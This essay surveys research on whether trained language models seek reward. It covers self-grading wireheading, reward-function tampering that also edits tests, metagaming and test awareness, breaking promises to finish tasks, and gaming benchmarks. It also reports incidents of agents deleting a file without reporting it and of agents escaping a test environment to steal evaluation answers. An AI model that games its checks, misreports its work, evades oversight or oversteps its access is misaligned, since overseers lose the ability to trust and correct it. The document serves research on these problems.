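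The prompts mentioned neither the task's objective nor its reward, so this gap is weak evidence that the model was pursuing a score. Behavior was misleading in another of their games, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a measure of whether it would let itself be interrupted, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. They attribute the wider gap to too little exploration, saying the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before trying a safer one.

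### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two language models direct control over their reward. (Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of succeeding.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. For summaries, accuracy meant overlap with a reference summary. The experiment had three conditions, with these results on summarization:

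| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | External score | Grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward near 1.0, accuracy about 0.05 |

The Honest condition is important because models may overrate their work even when nothing depends on the grade. On summarization, they overrated it by about 0.55 in the Honest condition and about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. More than half of the inflation therefore appeared without any incentive, and making the grade the reward added the rest. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, where the right answer is clearer.

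The self-grading prompt was the same in both conditions, so it gave the models no information about whether their grades mattered. The difference must have come from the updates.

A learned habit of giving the top grade would produce the extra inflation. The habit works for every article and is simple to encode. A goal of maximizing reward would produce the same grades, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Researchers could test for the difference by telling the trained model that low grades now earn more reward and seeing whether it switches to them.

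The models also did not have to give up the task to get the reward, since a model could write an excellent summary and still award itself full marks. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Accuracy earned nothing directly in this condition, which counts against Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat accuracy and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. Mistral may already have been able to do single-digit sums and kept most of that ability through training.

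### From flattery to editing the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns to exploit easy loopholes will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of increasingly serious loopholes. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with users' political views, then by praising poor work, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. Finally, they gave it access to code that included its own reward function. They had never rewarded it for editing that function.

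The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In 7 of those, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model given only ordinary helpfulness training never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Retraining the first model not to exploit the early loopholes made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

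In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner gives a lower count, 8 cases in about 33,000 trials, and says the result supports his view that such systems don't care about tampering with reward. Either count is hard to reconcile with a strong, general desire for reward, because the model could have tampered with its reward in every trial and almost never did.

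The most likely explanation for both the 45 cases and the low rate is a weak tendency to exploit any available loophole, carried over from the earlier tasks. A habit specific to reward functions can't explain the cases, because training had never reinforced one. Some of the edits may also have been attempts at repair, since Turner describes the reward function as clearly broken. Lack of opportunity can't explain the low rate, though the model may often have failed to notice what the edit would achieve.

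### Turner's test for a spontaneous reward-seeker

Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward-seeker, and the essay sets out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to meet three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
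- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing a stored value or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task isn't enough.

Researchers trying to refute a second, stricter prediction would also have to rule out stereotypes about AI as the cause, for instance by using a model that had never read about AI.

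As of December 2026, no published result appears to have met all three conditions. Denison's model fell far short of 70%, and its training deliberately rewarded exploiting loopholes. Africa and Ting's models controlled their reward almost completely, but only because the researchers used the models' own grades as the reward. Those models also never had to choose between reward and the task. Yudelson and Ivanov's models rarely looked for the file containing their reward function.

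The third condition also makes the test narrower than Turner's own definition of a reward-seeker, which depends only on what the system chooses. A coding agent that always preferred a broken program with a top score to a working program with a low one would fit the definition, but it wouldn't count as a counterexample to the prediction if it got its scores by hardcoding answers. An agent that misleads a reward model about its work is harder to classify, because this could count as either deceiving the grader or gaming the task.

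Systems may also fail the test because they never had a chance to learn the behavior. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter expects an AI to want to overwrite its reward only if it found opportunities to do so in training, and thinks these would be very hard to find in a professional training system. Another finds it plausible that AIs would discover them. Researchers could settle this by letting the model change its reward number during some training episodes. But if the model then learned to overwrite it, Turner could reasonably ask whether that still counted as standard training.

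## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

Few models get the chance to overwrite their own reward, so researchers also look for signs of reward-seeking in ordinary work. One way is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behavior changes. For example, a coding agent has a reason to care which quotation marks its grader prefers if its goal is a high score, but not if its only goal is a working program.

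### Why a reward-seeker passes ordinary tests

Langosco and colleagues exposed their agent's proxy goal by moving the coin. Exposing the goal of pleasing a grader is much harder, because whoever designs the test decides which answers count as correct and so becomes another grader to please. Suppose developers find that the coding agent hardcodes answers and write a new test that penalizes hardcoding. An agent that aims to write good code passes the test. An agent that aims for a high score also passes if it works out that hardcoding now lowers its score.

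Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. They don't use the model's written reasoning, which often doesn't match its final action. Like their definition of reward-seeking, this measure doesn't distinguish schemers from models that value approval for its own sake.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

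The easiest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is to write the new belief into the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this in a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They gave models short Python problems with a note that the grader rewards one coding style and that someone else prefers the opposite.

The method worked on models with a known aim. When the researchers instructed a model to maximize the grader's reward above all else, it followed the grader's preference, and models instructed to please users or OpenAI's leadership followed theirs. Without such instructions, two checkpoints from the training of o3 also leaned toward the grader. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

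However, the effect depended heavily on the note's wording and placement. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding one line of apparent metadata, which encourages models to think about whether they are being tested, made it favor the other side by 9 and 5 points. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint considered that the test might measure whether it would obey OpenAI's leadership even if that lowered its grade, and it sided with leadership. If it chose leadership because it thought the test rewarded obedience, it was still trying to please a grader.

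### Teaching the belief through documents

The main experiment avoids this problem by teaching the belief through further training, so that the prompt doesn't mention any conflict. The technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers train a model to predict the text of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two coding styles that work equally well. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a one-line shorthand called a comprehension.
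2. Choose a party to oppose the grader: users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
3. Fine-tune two copies of the model. One copy trains on about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and 4,600 in which the opposing party prefers for-loops. The other copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

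The result is the gap

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

where R is the share of programs that use a style f, G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the opposing party prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The documents include an opposing party because a model can infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from them that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions, inferred that leadership must want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt the grader's favorite style because it infers that users like it too. Documents in which users want the opposite should block that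 inference.

The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, because a model might copy behavior described in them. The researchers also matched the amount of text for each party.

In early experiments, models could state the implanted belief when asked but often failed to apply it while programming. The researchers therefore made the beliefs more prominent than the usual method does. They stopped mixing in ordinary text and dropped an opening marker that makes models less likely to bring up the implanted facts elsewhere.

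### Checking the method on known preferences

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. In the test that set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favor.

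The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the extra training moved it toward users on every set. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting changes in a model's priorities than at showing whether the model puts users or the grader first. These versions also learned from relatively few written examples, so their preferences may be shallower than those formed during reinforcement learning.

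### The grader's influence during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three pairs of coding styles, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed the coding in an ethically loaded situation, such as a request to file a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

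Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was at least 99.9% for each pairing. Pairings without the grader served as a control. Their gaps changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at following any preference they read about.

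The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but it probably shrank on a set of ethical dilemmas. The evidence comes from a single training run.

### Promises that block the task

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model needs a restricted editing tool to complete a programming job, but it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor not to use that tool. It can then finish the job only by breaking its promise.

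One set of documents described a grader that rewards task completion at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise and what two idealized models would do.

| Model | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
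| Always follows leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% broken | 9% broken |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

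Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents about a grader that rewards completion changed its behavior little. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. One would expect this if the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The early checkpoint became more honest with both sets of documents, perhaps because both drew its attention to honesty.

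The 9% figure is also relevant to Turner's question of whether a system would give up the task for the reward. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the job unfinished, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the job done. But the experiment covered only one kind of conflict in a coding environment, and the model never tried to interfere with its reward, so the result doesn't meet all of Turner's conditions for a counterexample.

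### Models trained to game their rewards

A narrow habit of gaming rewards, such as marking difficult tests as "skip", would not lead a model to adopt whichever coding style a grader favors. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

| Model | Average gap before this training | Average gap after it |
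|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are percentage-point gaps between the two fine-tuned copies, not rates of cheating. They are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. The other two pairs of styles showed the same trend.

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the researchers conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov thought that their own versions of the same two models had more likely learned specific tricks. Both accounts could be partly right. A model can easily follow a grader's known preference for loops, but finding a new way to manipulate a score takes exploration and skill. A model could therefore aim to satisfy graders in general and still exploit new graders inconsistently.

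The difference between the two models fits Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned about reward more explicitly. Yudelson and Ivanov's versions differed in a similar way.

### Other explanations for the gap

Later o3 checkpoints mentioned the implanted preferences more often in their written reasoning, so the growing gap might reflect better recall. To test this, the researchers kept only the attempts in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference. The average gap still grew for every pairing with the grader. But on the ten ethically loaded sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, so the comparison relies on a few unusual cases.

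The growth also appeared among attempts of similar length, so longer reasoning didn't explain it either. When asked to rate how realistic the documents were, the later checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for every party, so it didn't find the documents about users or leadership especially unconvincing.

It is harder to rule out that the models were considering only the grader's preference. On the four main sets of tasks, their reasoning almost never mentioned what users, leadership or EU law preferred. A model that recalls only the grader's preference doesn't notice a conflict, and it might assume that users want the same thing. The filter doesn't rule this out, because an attempt could pass by recalling the grader's preference alone.

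Højmark and colleagues provide a partial answer using fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b. The version trained to please leadership correctly identified EU law's preference only 27% of the time after training on documents about both parties, but every time after training on only the documents about EU law. The researchers infer that the model could learn either preference but gave priority to the party it was trained to please. If so, thinking mostly about the grader is itself a sign of reward-seeking, though it is different from knowing that the developers disagree and choosing the grader anyway. Some transcripts do show that choice. In one, a late o3 checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise.

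The coding-style tests also don't put the grader's preferences in conflict with the task. Both styles produce working programs, so a model that cares most about working code, and follows the grader's preference only when choosing between programs that work equally well, would show a large gap. The promise test comes closer to creating a conflict between the grader and the task, but it mixes this conflict with one about honesty.

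A small gap would also be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to affect its behavior.

### Forty-seven errors and five more

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already used synthetic documents to build a model with a hidden goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), they first trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models, each a feature that reward models rate highly although users don't want it. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five.

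A single motive, to do whatever reward models rate highly, covers all 52 errors, whereas 47 separate habits would miss the remaining five. The model already had the list of errors from the documents. The single motive is also a much shorter solution. At 30 bits per rule, as in the earlier illustration of exceptions, 47 rules would take 1,410 bits, while Carlsmith's upper limit for turning a known concept into a goal is about 50 bits.

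This is good evidence that a network can learn a general motive to score well with reward models from a limited set of examples. But the five untrained errors came from the same list as the other 47, and the model had read about all of them, so it didn't have to discover what an unfamiliar grader would reward. The researchers also set out to create this motive, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

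### Documents about the model itself

Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 taught models about their own supposed character. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two collections of synthetic documents. One describes Anthropic's model Claude as aiming to maximize reward and gaming its rewards whenever it can. The other describes Claude as following the user's intentions and never gaming its rewards. Neither collection contained examples of reward gaming.

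The researchers trained several models on each collection and gave them tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. These were the results for the largest model in the main series:

| Documents | Gamed the task | Reasoned about maximizing reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude never games its rewards | 3.5% | 2.2% |
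| Claude always games its rewards | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Training on documents that merely described reward hacking nearly doubled how often models did it. Claude Haiku, a separate model, showed similar results, though two of the smaller models in the series didn't follow the full pattern. More serious cheating stayed rare. Haiku tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and, briefly, on answer formats, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

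The documents about an honest Claude reduced gaming but increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of those documents described following the user's intentions as the best way to maximize reward. Reward-seeking can therefore increase while reward hacking decreases, depending on what a model believes earns reward.

These documents made claims about both Claude's character and what earns reward, so the experiment can't separate imitation from a response to new beliefs about reward. It supports Turner's worry that models might act out a stereotype from their training text. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the researchers put around 100 million tokens of documents on a single theme at the end of pretraining. Realistic helpfulness training afterward eliminated most of the serious misbehavior, though weaker effects sometimes remained, especially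 when that training used reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the documents could influence later reinforcement learning. They first trained models on examples of helpful answers, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They then put the models in a simple environment that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models learned to hack more, but those that had trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. This fits the earlier mathematical models, in which the outcome of training depends on how a system already tends to think.

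Synthetic documents don't always influence later training in the way researchers intend. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior. Telling a model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable kept the wider misbehavior low. Synthetic documents convinced a model that hacking was compatible with good behavior, but this belief didn't prevent the misbehavior. The model had defended the belief in debates and under adversarial prompting, so a model's professing a belief is weak evidence that the belief will affect what it learns.

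### What the text supplied

These experiments differ in how much of the reward-seeking came from the documents. Hu and colleagues used documents to supply nearly all of it, including the claims that Claude wants reward and that hacking is the way to get it. Their results show that text can make a model seek reward more, whatever reinforcement learning does on its own. Marks and colleagues used documents to teach the model the list of errors, then gave it the motive by training it on most of that list.

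Højmark and colleagues trained the early and late o3 checkpoints on the same documents, which supplied only beliefs about what each party wanted. The documents alone therefore can't explain why the late checkpoint followed the grader so much more. Reinforcement learning most likely strengthened a tendency to do what graders reward. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that training a model to perform well can make it seek reward more, even when no one is trying to produce a reward-seeker.

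This is weaker evidence that reward is the simplest goal, because the model had already learned the concepts of users, developers and graders in pretraining. The growing gap fits an argument from description length less well than it fits Christiano's argument that other goals lose reward.

Researchers could combine the contrastive documents with Turner's idea of testing a model that has never read about AI or reward. They would put that model and an ordinary one through the same reinforcement learning, then train both on the documents. Both models would then know what a grader is, so a larger gap in the ordinary model would suggest that it learned to pursue the grader's approval because it already had that concept during reinforcement learning. A small gap in the other model would be harder to interpret, because that model might have learned to please its grader without connecting what it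 pursued to the grader in the documents.

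## What has been observed in frontier models

Models also reason about graders in AI companies' ordinary training runs, where nobody has implanted beliefs about what earns reward. Researchers have studied this by reading what models write before they act and by counting how often models cheat. This evidence comes from the models people use, but it is harder to interpret than the results of a controlled experiment.

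### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In a March 2026 collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how "metagaming" changed during part of o3's training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

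The researchers measured metagaming by running checkpoints through a set of scenarios and using an automated monitor to flag written reasoning that contained it. For particular scenarios, they also measured other things separately, such as how often the model considered what would earn reward.

Metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of training included no alignment scenarios. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

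Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives also affected the increase. In another scenario, the model learns before a quiz that scoring above some threshold will block its deployment. Remarks about being tested increased over training in this version, but not when scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

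A search for the word "reward" would have missed much of this reasoning, because later checkpoints also used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was assessing them. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts.

More reasoning about graders didn't necessarily lead to worse behavior. In one scenario, the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, so it probably wasn't the main thing that reinforced this reasoning. The reasoning may also have helped with honest work. For example, a coding agent that expects hidden tests has a reason to check unusual inputs.

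The pattern also appears in models other than o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw metagaming increase in more recent training runs, and OpenAI reports explicit reasoning about graders in checkpoints of several frontier models. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe something similar in Claude Mythos 5, where signs of grader awareness inside the network became more common during training.

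### Why stated reasoning can fall while the disposition remains

After this stage, o3 went through further training, including alignment training, before its release. The effect on metagaming differed widely between scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
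| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row could mean that the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which.

They suggest how the disposition could survive alignment training. Suppose that this training penalizes false logs. A model that aims for a high grade can adapt by changing one belief, from "this grader rewards numbers that look right" to "this grader rewards honesty". That may be a smaller change than acquiring a new motive. Once the model has learned what is rewarded in such scenarios, it no longer needs to work it out in writing. If developers also penalize the written reasoning, they may teach the model to hide it.

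Metagaming rarely appears in everyday use. Monitoring and manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models, and both rates include only metagaming that appeared in a model's written reasoning.

### A toy environment for reasoning about reward

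*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes simple tests in which a reward field in the prompt contradicts the direct instructions by implying that an odd number will earn reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model gives an odd number.

The late o3 checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than either the early checkpoint or the released model. This order held when the researchers reworded the instructions, although the wording strongly affected the rates.

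Models increasingly followed the hint over training when the field was named "score" or "grade", but they didn't follow it when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss". This counts against the idea that the model just acts on anything conspicuous in its prompt. The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it entirely in its reasoning.

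The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt explained that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some transcripts, its reasoning included the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

One commenter on these results argues that the test works like an honesty test, because a schemer or an influence-seeker should avoid such an obvious hack, which reveals misalignment for almost no benefit. On this argument, a model that uses the hack is probably close to a pure reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode.

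A researcher who worked on the project disagrees. In the transcripts, the model often persuades itself that nobody will check or that the developers want it to follow the hint, so they don't show it knowingly giving itself away. A schemer might also correctly expect that such minor misbehavior wouldn't lead to serious retraining. The researcher concludes that if the model is some kind of reward-seeker, "we can't tell what it is".

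### Four readings of a model that writes about reward

Turner lists four things that a model might be doing when it writes that it should act in some way to get a higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating text in which AIs talk about reward. It might also want reward, either as a means to another goal or for its own sake.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya published a transcript that shows how hard it is to tell a model's possible goals apart. In the scenario, a model privately fills in a survey about upgrades it might receive in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". It wrote that it wanted to pass and needed whichever approach would be marked "CORRECT", and added,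 "we only care about grade for this conversation".

The model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and explains "pass" as completing tasks, but this loose wording can't be the whole explanation. A model whose only goal was to do the task well would give the board an accurate copy of its answers, whereas this one is choosing its answers by how they will score.

Imitation is harder to rule out. The model has read many stories and essays about AIs that want reward, and it may have gotten the idea from them. However, this kind of reasoning became more common while the pretraining text stayed the same, so reinforcement learning must at least have strengthened it. Terms like "watchers" and "aggregator" also seem more likely to have developed in training than to have come from the usual stereotype.

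The scenario gives the model a further goal, since a model that satisfies the board gets its upgrades. The remark about caring only about this conversation's grade counts against the idea that the model wants the upgrades, and best fits a desire for reward for its own sake. But a schemer that had made a habit of trying to do well in training might write the same thing. It is also only one remark in a long and confused passage, and a model's written reasons may not determine its answer.

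Changing the scenario so that the board has no power over the upgrades could partly show why the model tailors its answers. If the model then stopped tailoring them, it was probably doing so to get the upgrades. If it continued, it could still be imitating, acting from habit or pursuing the grade.

### How often models game their tasks

It is easier to count cases of specification gaming than to identify a model's motives. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings where a model can score highly by doing something unintended. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent can avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. The frontier models tested were all from 2025, and each gamed at least some of the time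 in most of the settings.

They also compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would take a rate from 10% to 27%.) The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code.

Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, because before reinforcement learning the models often couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The researchers also had no access to the frontier models' training data, so they couldn't tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

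More reasoning at the time of the task had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three the difference was within the error bars. If gaming were purely a reflex, extra reasoning might lead a model to reconsider, so this is slight evidence that the gaming is deliberate. However, the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort, which complicates this interpretation.

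The setting closest to a test of reward-seeking is a multiple-choice question with a note that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the highest average rates of gaming. Still, a model might choose the wrong answer because it takes the note as a sign of what the user wants.

Other surveys also find that models differ widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of forbidden shortcuts of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three GPT-5 models. These are minimum estimates because the institute's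 automated monitor may have missed some cases.

The largest differences appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

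| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gaming rates for Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so gaming isn't a fixed consequence of using reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI also thinks, based on its own tests, that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats.

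### Why gaming doesn't establish reward-seeking

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent pursuing reward might do that, but so might one whose only goal was to free up space, or one with a habit of deleting the largest file.

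According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A fixed habit can't easily explain the persistence and planning this took. But the goals "find the answers" and "pass the test" explain the break-in as well as "get reward" does.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cybersecurity tests in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. It attributes the incidents to security failures and two alignment problems described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither problem requires a desire for reward. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. Such environments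 could have taught the models a habit, a fixation on finishing tasks, or a desire for reward.

One case of gaming is weak evidence that a model is a reward-seeker, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is a reward-seeker, and that reward-seekers game 40% of the tasks that allow it while other models game 30%. Seeing the model game one task raises the chance to 25%. Now suppose that 80% of reward-seekers, but only 5% of other models, would change their coding style to match a new belief about the grader. Seeing that change instead would raise the chance from 20% to 80%.

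A low rate of gaming is equally ambiguous, because a reward-seeker won't cheat if it expects the grader to penalize cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could reflect good motives or accurate guesses about what the tests reward. There is some evidence that such guesses matter. The researcher who discussed the toy environment argues that part of the reason the released o3 games less is that it learned to recognize alignment tests.

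### The dispute over reflexes and pursuit

One critic of the reward-seeking account distinguishes reflexes from flexible pursuit. A reflex is a behavior that training rewarded and that the model continues regardless of what it learns about its situation, while pursuit changes with the evidence. The critic, who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, thinks almost all the faults people see in everyday work are reflexes. For instance, Fable can explain exactly why a user dislikes its mannerisms and then keep using them, whereas a model trying to please that user would stop.

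The critic also reports that Sol essentially never cheats in ordinary programming work. But Sol cheated so much in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. A model that sought reward in every context would likely also waste effort looking for a grader in ordinary conversations.

A researcher on the contrastive-belief study replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that the study shows this more rigorously than anecdotes can. The researcher adds that other heavy users see models cheat in everyday coding, and that nobody claims they cheat all the time.

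The critic accepts that models adapt to graders in some contexts, so the remaining disagreement is about when they do. The critic says that models pursue reward when a task looks graded, but mostly don't in ordinary conversation. The critic has noticed that Claude models fixate on a score when they can see one, but use better judgment when given the same criteria as guidance. This observation is informal, but it would be easy to test properly.

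Others suggest different explanations. Models may behave worse on long, unsupervised tasks than on short ones with frequent human feedback. Or developers may train everyday skills with detailed criteria that are hard to exploit, so that helping the user is the easiest way to score well. If so, a model could be helpful in ordinary conversations and still be seeking reward.

The critic also questions whether metagaming is a clear enough concept to measure. A prompt doesn't state exactly what its scenario includes, so a model often has to think about who wrote it and why. In one published transcript, the question itself was whether a piece of text was part of a process by which developers oversee the model. The researcher agrees that the concept is loose but thinks many cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because an unmentioned monitor might catch it.

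### Where observation and experiment differ

Observations of frontier models provide evidence that models reason about graders without any documents to prompt them, which the belief experiments can't provide. The observations also show how this behavior varies between ordinary use and testing. But the metagaming study, the toy environment and the main contrastive-belief results all rely on checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement across three separate training runs would be.

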